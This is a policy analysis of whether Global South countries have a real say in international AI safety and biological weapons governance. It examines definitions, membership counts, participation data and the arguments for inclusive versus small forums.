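# Global South Representation in International AI Safety and Biosecurity Discussions

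## What the terms mean and where the rules are discussed

Most of the world's people live in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but a much smaller set of countries, mainly in North America and Europe, set up most of the meetings where governments discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The rules against biological weapons and epidemics are older, and nearly every state has signed up to them. Governments and scholars dispute whether the majority of the world's people have a real say in either field. Those who think the majority is excluded cite a 2024 United Nations count, which found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) reject both the picture of southern states as passive takers of other people's rules and the idea that these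 states form one bloc. Part of the disagreement comes from the terms themselves.

### Who counts as the Global South

The Global South is a loose group of countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, developing Asia and the Pacific. The term is not strictly geographic, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. It spread after the Cold War. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), people stopped saying "Third World" because the Soviet bloc, the "Second World", no longer existed and because the phrase had come to sound insulting. Speakers now most often mean the Group of 77 (G77), an alliance of developing countries that negotiates together at the UN. The G77 says it began with 77 members in 1964 and has 134 today. The UN does not use G77 membership to define the Global South, according to an explainer in The Independent.

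Some authors prefer "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose communities others have racialised as minorities. Unlike "Global South", the term emphasises population size and race. It is harder to use for counting countries, since nobody keeps a membership list and there is no agreed threshold for marginalisation.

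Diplomats work with blocs, which do have membership lists. The Non-Aligned Movement, a Cold War grouping of states that joined neither side, has about 120 members, according to the Oman Observer's *What Is the Global South?*. Many of them negotiate together in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons, as the "Group of the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States". The words "and Other States" allow the group to include China, which is not a member of the movement. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes each group's members. Its *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*, which predates the latest accessions, places 125 of 185 parties in the non-aligned group. Argentina and Türkiye belong to the Western Group. Tajikistan, a G77 member, coordinates the Eastern European Group.

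Economists and aid agencies group countries by income instead. Every July the World Bank places economies in four groups by gross national income per person, and the lower three make up the low- and middle-income countries. Until June 2026, an economy counted as high-income if that figure was above $13,935. A country can change groups even if its people live just as they did before. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) gives two such cases from July 2026. Jordan rose to upper-middle income after its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%.

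Five states show how much depends on the choice of list.

| Definition | China | Singapore | Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 | Disputed | In | In | Out |
| Non-aligned group in the BWC | In | In | In | Out |
| Low- and middle-income countries | In | Out | Out | In |
| Cai and Guan's typology | Out | In, with reservations | In, with reservations | In |

Each of the five counts as southern under some definitions but not others. The income test also excludes small states that most people would call southern. IASAS's *World Bank Group country classifications by income level*, a copy of the Bank's list for the year to June 2026, puts Barbados, the Bahamas, and Antigua and Barbuda in the high-income group. The choice of definition can greatly change the count for a small forum. When the international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that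 test advanced AI models) first met in November 2024, its members included Kenya and Singapore, so it had two southern members by the G77 list and one by income.

Counting China as part of the Global South adds 1.4 billion people and one of the two leading producers of AI models. Without China, the South still has most of the world's population but almost none of the AI model production. In the Stanford University figures that Cai and Guan use, all countries other than the United States and China together produced fewer than ten significant models in 2025. Governments also disagree about whether to include China. The G77 issues joint declarations as "the Group of 77 and China", while India invited 120 countries to its Voice of the Global South Summit in January 2023 but left China out, as a commentary in the state-owned China Daily (2023) noted.

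### How far southern states differ from one another

In a study published in July 2026 for the World AI Conference, Cai and Guan sort countries into four types by their AI capacity and their governments' main AI policy goals. They first grade a country's capacity using data on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulatory institutions. They then judge its government's main goal from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships.

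Most African Union members, including Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda, are "development-first", meaning they have little computing power and want AI mainly for farming, health and schools. The "rule-balancing" type centres on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members use non-binding regional guidelines to avoid being tied too closely to American, European or Chinese rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are "sovereignty-shaping", with large enough markets or enough money to promote their own rules. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly fall under "external-embedding", borrowing rules from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body because they lack the staff to write their own.

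Countries in the Global South differ widely in digital infrastructure and internet access. Rwanda has about three data centres and 32% of its people online, while India has roughly 296 data centres and nearly everyone in the UAE is online. The paper concludes from these differences that the South will probably not become a third pole in AI politics. It expects loose coalitions on single issues instead, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages. It also warns that India, Brazil and the Gulf states speak for developing countries while pursuing their own industrial advantage, so they do not always represent the others faithfully.

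The four types are less distinct than their labels suggest. According to the study, a pronounced gap in government AI readiness separates the two stronger types, broadly in the world's top 60, from the two weaker ones. Yet its own figures put sovereignty-shaping South Africa 65th and Mexico 77th, behind external-embedding Uruguay at 55th. The study covers about 22 of more than 150 economies, and by its own account its capability grades rest in considerable part on estimates. Another concern is that the study comes from a Chinese university and groups China with the United States and the EU as a power that southern states respond to, while China's diplomacy in the G77 suggests that it is closer to the South. The claim that the South is not one actor still holds, because the raw figures on data centres and internet access support it without the four types.

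### Two meanings of safety, and two words for dangerous biology

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In the narrow sense, the term covers catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or act outside its operators' control. The broad sense also includes harm from systems already in use, such as a loan-scoring program that turns down applicants from one ethnic group. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy uses the broad sense. Okolo and Raji list pollution, bias, unemployment and the erosion of African knowledge among its risk categories. Cai and Guan find that development-first governments resist an agenda confined to frontier models, though they do not deny the dangers of AI. A researcher who counts only meetings on catastrophic risk will therefore probably find fewer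 southern officials than one who counts every meeting on harm from AI, though both counts are valid.

Biosafety means measures against accidental infection or release in laboratories, such as from a torn glove. Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate misuse, theft or release of dangerous biological material, which a vial missing from a locked freezer may indicate. The two overlap in practice, because staff can use the same sample inventory to help avoid accidents and to detect theft. Farmers and customs officers also use "biosecurity" for keeping out pests and animal diseases, which is a separate subject.

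### Membership, attendance and influence

A state can belong to a forum, send staff to its meetings, and influence its decisions. Imagine a small country, Talora, that joined the BWC in the 1990s. Membership costs it almost nothing. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) estimates that Djibouti, Eritrea or Somalia would each contribute 21 dollars if they joined. Sending staff to meetings is more expensive. By mid-2026, the working group on strengthening the convention had spent 50 working days on substantive matters, according to CBW Events (2026), a calendar of meetings on chemical and biological weapons. Talora has two diplomats in Geneva, who also cover health, trade and human rights. One of them reads a statement on the first morning and leaves for a meeting in another building. Over the next two weeks, larger delegations draft the compromise,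 which includes none of Talora's three proposals.

Talora is counted among both the treaty's members and the speakers, and only a line-by-line comparison of the drafts would show that it had no effect. Most statistics on representation therefore cover membership and participation, which researchers can read off a list of parties or participants. Tracing influence means following a proposal through a negotiation and ruling out other reasons for a change in the text. Remedies can also increase participation without increasing influence. The BWC's sponsorship programme, for example, helps experts from national capitals attend meetings in Geneva but does no more than that. Consensus decision-making makes influence harder still to assess, because a delegation too small to write a text may still be able to block one.

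### Where states meet, and which rules bind them

Small groups of countries were early to set guidelines for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Both texts are voluntary, but lawmakers elsewhere draw on them. Okolo and Raji object that frameworks such as the OECD's are gaining influence without including most Global Majority countries.

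At each AI summit, a host brings together governments and companies. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland is due to host one in 2027. The summits end in political declarations with no legal force. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) calls their effects "uneven and unclear at best". Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

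At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU committed to a network of AI safety institutes. The institutes work on how to test models and cannot make law, but a testing method can become a requirement in practice once regulators or large buyers adopt it. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Every member state has a seat at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can bind states, but Oweke describes how they might lead to binding rules. Summaries of the Dialogue feed into talks between governments, which inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both bodies.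 He expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028. States could use it to open negotiations on a legal instrument or to end the UN's work on AI.

Most binding rules on AI are made outside these forums. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters, and governments that want access to that market tend to copy parts of it. American export controls determine who may buy the most advanced chips. The 2024 convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, binds only states that ratify it. Cai and Guan argue that southern countries are most vocal on the platforms with the most legitimacy and the least binding force, and have the least influence where decisions are binding.

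That holds for AI much better than for biology. The BWC has been in force since 1975. UNODA counts 189 member states, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190, and the non-aligned group makes up about two-thirds of them. Parties must never develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and each must take national measures to enforce the ban. Under Article X, they also promise to exchange materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology. Enforcement is the weak point because the treaty has neither a verification regime nor an implementing body, as NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out. States file yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their laboratories, but nobody can compel them to. The next review conference is due in 2027.

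A second obligation on biological weapons comes from the UN Security Council, which has only fifteen members. Its resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires all UN members to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups.

The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with outbreaks whatever their cause. Its International Health Regulations legally bind states to act on health emergencies that could cross borders, but carry no penalty for governments that ignore them. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in 2025, will bind only the states that ratify it. The agreement's planned Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system would tie the sharing of pathogens to access to vaccines, tests and medicines.

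## Why who takes part might matter, and the case for small groups

Supporters of wider participation mainly argue that people who bear a risk should have a say in how governments control it, that people left out of the discussions know of hazards that participants miss, and that states are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

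### Fairness, knowledge and compliance

A model trained in California can spread false news in Nairobi, and a virus that escapes from one laboratory can infect people on every continent. The argument from fairness combines these facts with a moral principle, that people who bear a risk others create have a right to a say in how governments control it. It also depends on the assumption that a seat for their government gives them that say. If all of this is true, exposed countries should have seats where governments write the rules.

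Researchers could test the claim about harm by tracing injuries in countries without a seat to products that companies built elsewhere. The claim would be weaker if most of the damage stayed in the countries that build the models. To test the assumption that governments speak for their citizens, researchers could compare what a government says abroad with what its citizens tell pollsters. Surveys can't settle whether people affected by a decision should have a say in it, but people already accept a similar principle at home. A town council normally hears from residents before it approves a chemical plant, even if its engineers are sure the plant is safe. The principle doesn't specify how much say each person should get, which could range from a hearing to a veto.

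The argument from knowledge starts from the claim that some hazards depend on local conditions, such as the language people use with a chatbot or the distance to the nearest hospital laboratory. People who live with those conditions probably notice the hazards earlier. The argument holds only if their knowledge does not reach the rule-makers in some other way, which is its most doubtful part. A ministry in London can hire a Kenyan epidemiologist, or read her papers, without giving Kenya a vote. Good evidence would be a case where a newcomer to a forum raised a hazard that nobody else had listed and the members then changed the rule. The case would count for little if published research had already described the hazard. The argument also supports seats for specialists more than seats for diplomats.

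The argument from compliance appeals to the self-interest of the states already taking part. The argument is that they will eventually need the cooperation of many other countries to control the risk, and that states more readily keep rules they helped to write. It also assumes that later rewards, such as access to markets, cannot fully make up for leaving a country out at the start. Governments that care about a subject are more likely both to attend the negotiations and to obey the result, so comparing a treaty's founders with states that joined later is not a fair test. A better comparison would use states that missed the drafting for reasons unrelated to their interest in the subject, such as colonies that became independent after others had signed. If these states broke the rules no more often than the founders did, that would be evidence against the argument.

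In the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, suggests that the strongest reason for involving more states is that a regime for AI has to be global to be effective. He compares AI to climate change and pandemics, and to terrorism and cybercrime, where bad actors can move or hide their location. This is an argument for rules that cover every country, but a rule can do that without every country having drafted it. The claim that states follow rules better when they help write them still needs its own support.

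### The Centre for the Governance of AI's case for inclusion

Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published a blog post by Adan in favour of inviting more countries. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* is written for policymakers in rich countries, so most of its reasons concern their own interests. The views are Adan's and not the centre's.

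She argues that as AI development gets cheaper and technical knowledge spreads, the capabilities that a few countries have today will probably reach many more. For some dangers, one careless country is enough to undo everyone else's restraint. Her example is biological design tools, AI programs that help scientists design biological molecules. They need relatively little computing power, so many countries may already have the resources to build harmful ones. If a single government fails to stop someone from publishing a tool that is useful for making weapons, people everywhere are at risk. She concludes that an exclusive regime will usually fail unless it eventually admits more states.

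That conclusion is about the long run, so someone could accept it and still invite southern states only once the text was finished. Adan therefore adds that states invited early are more likely to stay committed. She also thinks a first draft can lock in features or framings that later make it hard to win wider support. For example, poorer countries may see a text that concentrates on stopping the spread of dangerous technology as an obstacle to their development. As evidence for involving states early, she cites two agreements led by rich countries that, in her account, "seemingly faltered" because leaving other countries out made them mistrustful.

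Adan gives three other reasons. Countries that the West leaves out may turn to China, which had announced an AI study group within the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Southern countries also have expertise to offer, some of it from gathering and labelling the data on which companies train AI. Finally, she argues that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply. The point about China gives only the West a reason to include these countries, and an official in Beijing could use the same reasoning to court them. Rival groupings have since appeared. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute, names the American-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO. This fits Adan's prediction, though rivalry between the United States and China would explain it equally well.

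### Why the two agreements failed

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) was meant to be a binding treaty on how governments treat foreign investors. The OECD's members, who eventually numbered 29, opened negotiations in 1995 and planned to finish in 1997. Other countries would be able to join once the treaty was complete. The talks ended in December 1998 without an agreement.

Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, gives two causes for the treaty's failure. He had been the OECD's chief economist and supported the treaty's aims, so he had little sympathy for its critics. The first cause was disagreement among the members. The United States wanted to limit exceptions for cultural industries and for preferences inside the European Union. The Europeans wanted to restrain American laws that penalise foreign companies for dealing with Cuba, and to make the treaty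 apply to individual American states. The second cause was public opposition. After someone posted the confidential draft on the internet in August 1997, environmental groups, trade unions, churches and many others campaigned against it, and politicians who had barely noticed the talks began to fear they would lose votes over them. France left in October 1998. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, also points to disagreements among the members and opposition from civil society.

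*Lessons from the MAI* (1999), by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, gives a similar account. It says that business lost interest after the negotiators left out taxation and it became clear that markets would not open much further, and that new centre-left governments had other priorities. Late in the account, it mentions developing countries' lack of direct input as "an added difficulty".

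Exclusion probably mattered more than that phrase suggests, but in a different way from the one Adan describes. OECD economies were already largely open to each other's investors. Of roughly 1,700 bilateral investment treaties worldwide, fewer than one in ten linked two OECD countries. UNCTAD reports that some supporters mainly wanted developing countries to join, and governments were unsure that many would. Henderson adds that businesses valued the treaty less once they saw that only a few countries outside the OECD were likely to sign. Mistrust may not have played a part, since a government may stay out of a treaty simply because its terms are bad for it.

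Including more southern governments might not have saved the agreement. Canada and some EU members wanted to move the talks to the World Trade Organization (WTO) so that developing countries could participate fully. According to *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a briefing for the US Congress (Jackson, 1999), American negotiators opposed the move because they thought it would reopen settled points and add disputes between rich and poor countries to those among the rich. When France left, its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, asked for new talks at the WTO with "all the players, notably developing countries", as European Sources Online reported. Some observers doubted that fairness was his motive. SUNS (1998), a trade bulletin, reported a belief that France hoped developing countries would resist the investor rights the United States wanted. If so, France favoured a wider forum partly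 because it expected a weaker agreement there.

The MAI also cannot show whether states obey rules they helped to write, because its negotiators never finished any rules. Henderson disputes the weaker claim that states will not join a treaty others designed. Mexico joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade about 40 years after its founders concluded it, and every applicant to the European Community has had to accept its existing law in full. These are good counterexamples, but in both cases newcomers gained a large reward, access to markets. An AI safety agreement made up mostly of obligations would attract fewer latecomers, unless joining also brought something outsiders want, such as advanced chips.

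The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which set stricter standards for enforcing intellectual property rights across borders, is a weaker precedent. The European Parliament's *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* (2012) lists Mexico, Morocco and Singapore among the parties, so the agreement was not a purely northern project. It also records the Parliament's vote on 4 July 2012 to refuse consent, by 478 to 39 with 165 abstentions, which kept out the EU and all its member states.

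David Martin, the member who had recommended rejection, said that ACTA was too vague and could endanger citizens' liberties, according to the European Parliament's press release. Dür and Mateo (2014) trace ACTA's defeat to a campaign that a small number of citizen groups started with few resources, despite strong business support for the agreement. Concern for poor countries may have played some part, since the Parliament's Development Committee gave a negative opinion, as did the committees for trade, industry, legal affairs and civil liberties, according to Jasserand's legal note *European Parliament* (2012). In the EU, at least, ACTA failed because of opposition inside one of the parties that had negotiated it. Both precedents are therefore better evidence for consulting the public early than for inviting more governments.

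### The case for small groups

Few states host the companies that build frontier models. According to Chatham House, most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are in the United States and China. If those two governments imposed good safety rules on their own developers, signatures from a hundred other states would add little protection for now. But followed strictly, this reasoning would limit the forum to two members and give Italy no better claim to a seat than Brazil. It also depends on capability staying concentrated in those two countries. Many countries now choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models with open weights, which users can download and run on their own machines. The argument is therefore strong for rules about training the most advanced models and much weaker for the cheap biological tools that worry Adan.

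Small groups should also agree faster. The G8 Research Group at the University of Toronto used this argument to defend holding investment talks at the OECD. The OECD had 29 members, which accounted for about 90 percent of the world's stock of foreign direct investment. The WTO had 132 members, and the previous round of world trade talks had lasted seven years. Settling differences between every pair of members would take 406 negotiations among 29 countries and 8,646 among 132. Countries in large forums can reduce that number by negotiating in blocs such as the G77. Despite the OECD's smaller size, its members failed to agree in more than three years.

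The MAI's ambition was as much of a problem as the number of countries. UNCTAD concluded that the more countries take part, the more modest and gradual the agenda may need to be. Chesterman cites human rights as a precedent, since governments deliberately began with shallow commitments that many states would accept. A group that wants strict rules quickly therefore has a good reason to stay small, provided its members agree on what those rules should be.

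A small group's rules can spread later. Adan mentions the EU's data protection law, which influenced legislation around the world, and the global minimum tax rate, which was first discussed by the OECD and the G20 and later expanded to more than 130 countries. The tax plan is as much a precedent for gradual widening as for exclusion. Chatham House proposes a similar compromise, in which small coalitions develop common standards under a UN framework and other states can adopt them. States outside a coalition would still receive a text others had written, so Adan's worry about first drafts would remain.

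Opponents of universal forums point out that a few states can block them. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017, but they still disagree about what counts as such a weapon. Yet Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy these weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments, so a smaller meeting of the capable states would bring together the most reluctant ones. Blocking also depends on the decision rule. The OECD also works by consensus, so one government's refusal was enough to end the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. Majority voting would prevent that, but the majority might adopt rules that the states with the technology ignore. In the biological weapons talks and at the WHO, developing countries have instead used blocking to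 bargain.

A government with a seat may not speak for its people. Some governments hold no free elections, and others may care more about a national technology company than about the citizens it harms. Henderson, arguing against campaign groups that wanted to join negotiations, holds that nobody else can claim to speak for a country's people when it has an elected and accountable government. By that standard, an unelected government has a much weaker claim to be their only voice. This weakens the fairness argument, but it does not favour the present small forums, whose members may not speak for their people either. European officials negotiated ACTA, but more than two million people signed a petition against it and the European Parliament rejected it. Excluding a country's government also does not give its people a voice. Researchers and civil society groups could contribute some of the views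 that an unrepresentative government leaves out, though they too may speak mainly for themselves.

Finally, a seat may be only a token. Eight governments from outside the OECD, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, joined the MAI talks as observers from September 1997, several months after the original deadline. Henderson thought that their participation helped. By then, however, the members had already chosen the treaty's basic design, so the observers could not take part early, as Adan recommends. Whether a token seat has any value depends on the reason for offering it. An observer who can speak but not vote may still warn of a hazard, which is enough for the argument from knowledge. Fairness requires more, because people do not have a say if nobody has to consider their views. A token seat could even reduce compliance if officials go home believing that the hosts invited them only for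 show.

### Whether states are the right place to look

Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that counted the states outside the leading AI initiatives, doubts that the number of states taking part is the main problem. He thinks the larger gap may be between states and companies, since private firms decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release them. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. On this view, a country could gain an equal voice at the UN and still have no influence over the models its citizens use.

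Some governments do have power over these companies, as Chesterman acknowledges, citing the American export controls on chips. This power depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration added controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that make a model work, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Cybersecurity worries later led the Trump administration to provide for government checks before release, but these were voluntary and the benchmarking process was secret.

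The power of AI companies widens the inequality between states, because frontier developers operate from a small number of countries whose governments can order them to change a model or delay its release. Kenya's government, for example, can restrict how people use a model in Kenya, but the developer may prefer losing a small market to redesigning its product. To get the model itself changed, Kenya has to persuade either the company or a government with power over the company, and an international forum is one of the few places where it can ask such a government directly.

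## How many countries join, attend and sign

The most often quoted membership figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023. The Advisory Body checked which countries were parties to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 (61%) had joined none, 68 (about 35%) had joined some but not all, and seven (just under 4%) had joined all of them.

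The sample consisted of the OECD's and G20's AI principles, both from 2019; a 2022 ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group of governments; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the G7 members were in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

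### What the count of 118 measures

Readers can learn almost nothing from the number of countries that had joined every initiative in the sample, because the choice of initiatives determined it in advance. Only seven countries belong to the G7, so no more than seven could have joined them all. The initiatives also overlap. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, and the Seoul summit followed up on Bletchley, so a country in one group had a good chance of appearing several times.

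Most of the 118 countries had no way to join several of these forums, because the G7 and the G20 choose their own members and the British and Korean governments decided whom to invite to their summits. A country's absence from those four reflects the choices of the members and hosts, and is not evidence of how interested its government is in AI. Governments outside the OECD can adhere to its principles, but some of the 118 may never have asked to.

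The Advisory Body left out three UN texts that would have changed the result: UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and on building countries' AI capacity. Nearly every country adopted the UNESCO text as a member of UNESCO, so including it alone would have reduced the count of 118 countries to almost zero. The Advisory Body disclosed the omission in a footnote and described its sample as non-UN. But it was also recommending a UN scientific panel, a UN policy dialogue and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, and counting only forums outside the UN makes the strongest case for them.

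Regional and Chinese-led efforts are also missing from the seven initiatives. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, covers 55 countries, as Okolo and Raji note. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, mentions China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A government such as Zambia's or Laos's may have taken part in several discussions of AI without appearing in any of the seven.

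Leaving out UNESCO is still defensible when the concern is catastrophic risk, because its recommendation is about ethics, while the Bletchley and Seoul declarations dealt with frontier AI. A health ministry can follow UNESCO's advice for years without learning what government testers found in a new model. The figure of 118 is therefore a reasonable count of states outside the main groups where governments first discussed frontier safety, but a poor count of states that have made no commitments on AI.

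The method also counts states rather than people, so it gives China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, G20 members with about two-fifths of the world's population between them, the same weight individually as Tuvalu. Once the rest of the G20 and the OECD are added, well over half of the world's people live in a country that had joined at least one initiative. The count therefore supports the claim that most governments did not take part, but not the claim that most people had no government taking part. Which of the two matters more depends on the argument for inclusion. If the argument is fairness, India's signature does not give people in Nepal representation. If it is compliance, the number of governments matters because each has to enforce the rules on its own territory.

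Finally, the count of 118 excluded countries is two years old and out of date. Any of the 118 that endorsed the declarations from the 2025 Paris summit or the 2026 New Delhi summit would no longer be counted. Every UN member also has a seat in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which did not exist when the Advisory Body made its count.

Some forums, such as the network of AI safety institutes, would stay small even if they invited every country. When the network first met, only two of its members were southern countries by the G77 list. Its work is testing, so a state needs a public body with technical staff and access to computing power to take part. The UN AI Advisory Body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, which can be true only if China does not count as one. Testing a model takes far less computing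 power than training it, so a country without such a cluster could still take part, but one without a public body to do the testing might not be able to. Okolo and Raji counted only about 13 African countries with a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025.

### Who is still outside the Biological Weapons Convention

Almost every government has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It had 189 members in September 2025, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit for a UN conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same number for December 2025. The two newest members at that point were Comoros, which joined in February 2025, and Kiribati, which joined in May. CBW Events (2025) noted that with Kiribati's accession, every country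 in the Asia-Pacific region was a member.

Eight states were still not parties to the Biological Weapons Convention: Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria. All except Israel belong to the G77, and five are in Africa. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the convention but never ratified it.

The eight states still outside the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have different reasons for not joining. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report on universalization activities* (2024) grouped the states then outside by how close they were to joining. Egypt, Israel and Syria were not expected to act soon. Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti and Somalia were waiting for information or help, or had other priorities. Chad had started the process. Comoros and Kiribati were well advanced, and both joined within seven months of the report, so the assessment seems to have been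 good. The remaining gap is partly due to politics and partly due to overstretched governments, and outside help can address only the second cause.

Getting even a few countries to join has taken considerable help. Before Kiribati joined, UN officials ran a regional workshop in Brisbane, met its ambassador in New York and brought a delegation to Geneva, with money from the European Union and Australia. Comoros needed a parliamentary visit, a workshop and a vote in its National Assembly, then took another seven months to deposit the paperwork.

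The Biological Weapons Convention took half a century to reach near-universal membership. The Central African Republic signed when it opened on 10 April 1972 but did not ratify until September 2018. Côte d'Ivoire signed in May 1972 and ratified in 2016. Canada signed on the opening day and ratified five months later, but some other wealthy or powerful countries were slower. West Germany joined in 1983, and France and China acceded in 1984. In 1980, membership still had large gaps among the great powers as well as in Africa.

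### Who turns up

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and disarmament, collected data on the meetings of thirteen disarmament forums between 2010 and 2014. The forums included the BWC, the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. *Patterns in participation* (Minor, 2016) reported that poorer countries were behind at every step. They were less likely to join a treaty, and low-income countries on average took longer to ratify than high-income ones. Once they had joined, poorer countries were less likely to submit required reports, attend meetings, speak or hold a formal post such as chair. When they did attend, they sent fewer people. The one exception was the landmine ban, which low-income countries have not been slower to ratify since 2003.

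Landmines have done most of their harm in poor countries, which may explain that exception. Governments with few diplomats may still act quickly on a treaty that addresses a problem in their own countries, but one case isn't enough to establish this.

Hugo and Egeland (2020) continued the work for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation, in *Patterns of participation in multilateral disarmament forums*. They catalogued all 13,696 delegates on the official participant lists of 24 meetings in seven forums between 2015 and 2018. Least developed and other low-income states attended 11.6 of the 24 meetings on average, while states too rich to qualify for development aid attended 18.8. In between, lower-middle-income countries averaged 15.2 meetings, slightly more than the 14.1 for upper-middle-income countries.

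Hugo and Egeland argue that income per person is the wrong measure. India is a lower-middle-income country with more than a billion people and a foreign service of about 600 officers. Belize ranks above it by income, but its economy is about 1,400 times smaller. When Hugo and Egeland grouped states by the total size of their economies, attendance rose with each step up in size. Countries with economies below $5 billion averaged 6.5 meetings, and those with economies above $500 billion averaged 21.3. Part of that gap arises because small states had not joined some of the treaties, but the pattern was much the same when they counted only states entitled to attend as members.

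An average for the whole Global South combines India, which can staff nearly any meeting it cares about, with island states that can staff very few. In these data, small size is a bigger obstacle than poverty, and it affects some rich countries too. Iceland, with an income above $70,000 per person, was among the twelve states whose delegations averaged fewer than two people.

Location also made a large difference to attendance. Of the countries with the smallest economies, 74% registered for the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, where most UN members have a permanent mission, but only 5% registered for meetings on the landmine ban. Countries may also stay away by choice. When states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons in New York in 2017, 60% of the smallest economies registered but only 8 of the 23 largest did. Hugo and Egeland attribute this to the large economies' reliance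 on nuclear weapons in their defence policies. An attendance list does not show whether an absent government could not afford the trip or objected to the meeting.

### Attendance at the biological weapons meetings in 2025

In Hugo and Egeland's data, an average of 66% of BWC members registered for the treaty's meetings. The newest comparable figure is 63%, from the BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), which lists 119 of the 189 members as taking part in Geneva in December 2025. Nine states have joined the treaty since 2017, but the share attending ordinary meetings has barely changed.

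Sorting the names by region shows where the absences are.

| Region | Members of the BWC | Took part in December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | 25 | 93% |
| Africa | 49 | 26 | 53% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Pacific islands | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| All members | 189 | 119 | 63% |

Seventy members did not attend, 50 of them from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. Two of the three Pacific island countries that attended, Kiribati and Micronesia, had joined within the previous eighteen months and had visited Geneva as guests of the UN in August 2024. Tuvalu had been on the same visit but did not attend. Some wealthy members were also absent, including New Zealand, Luxembourg, Monaco and Liechtenstein.

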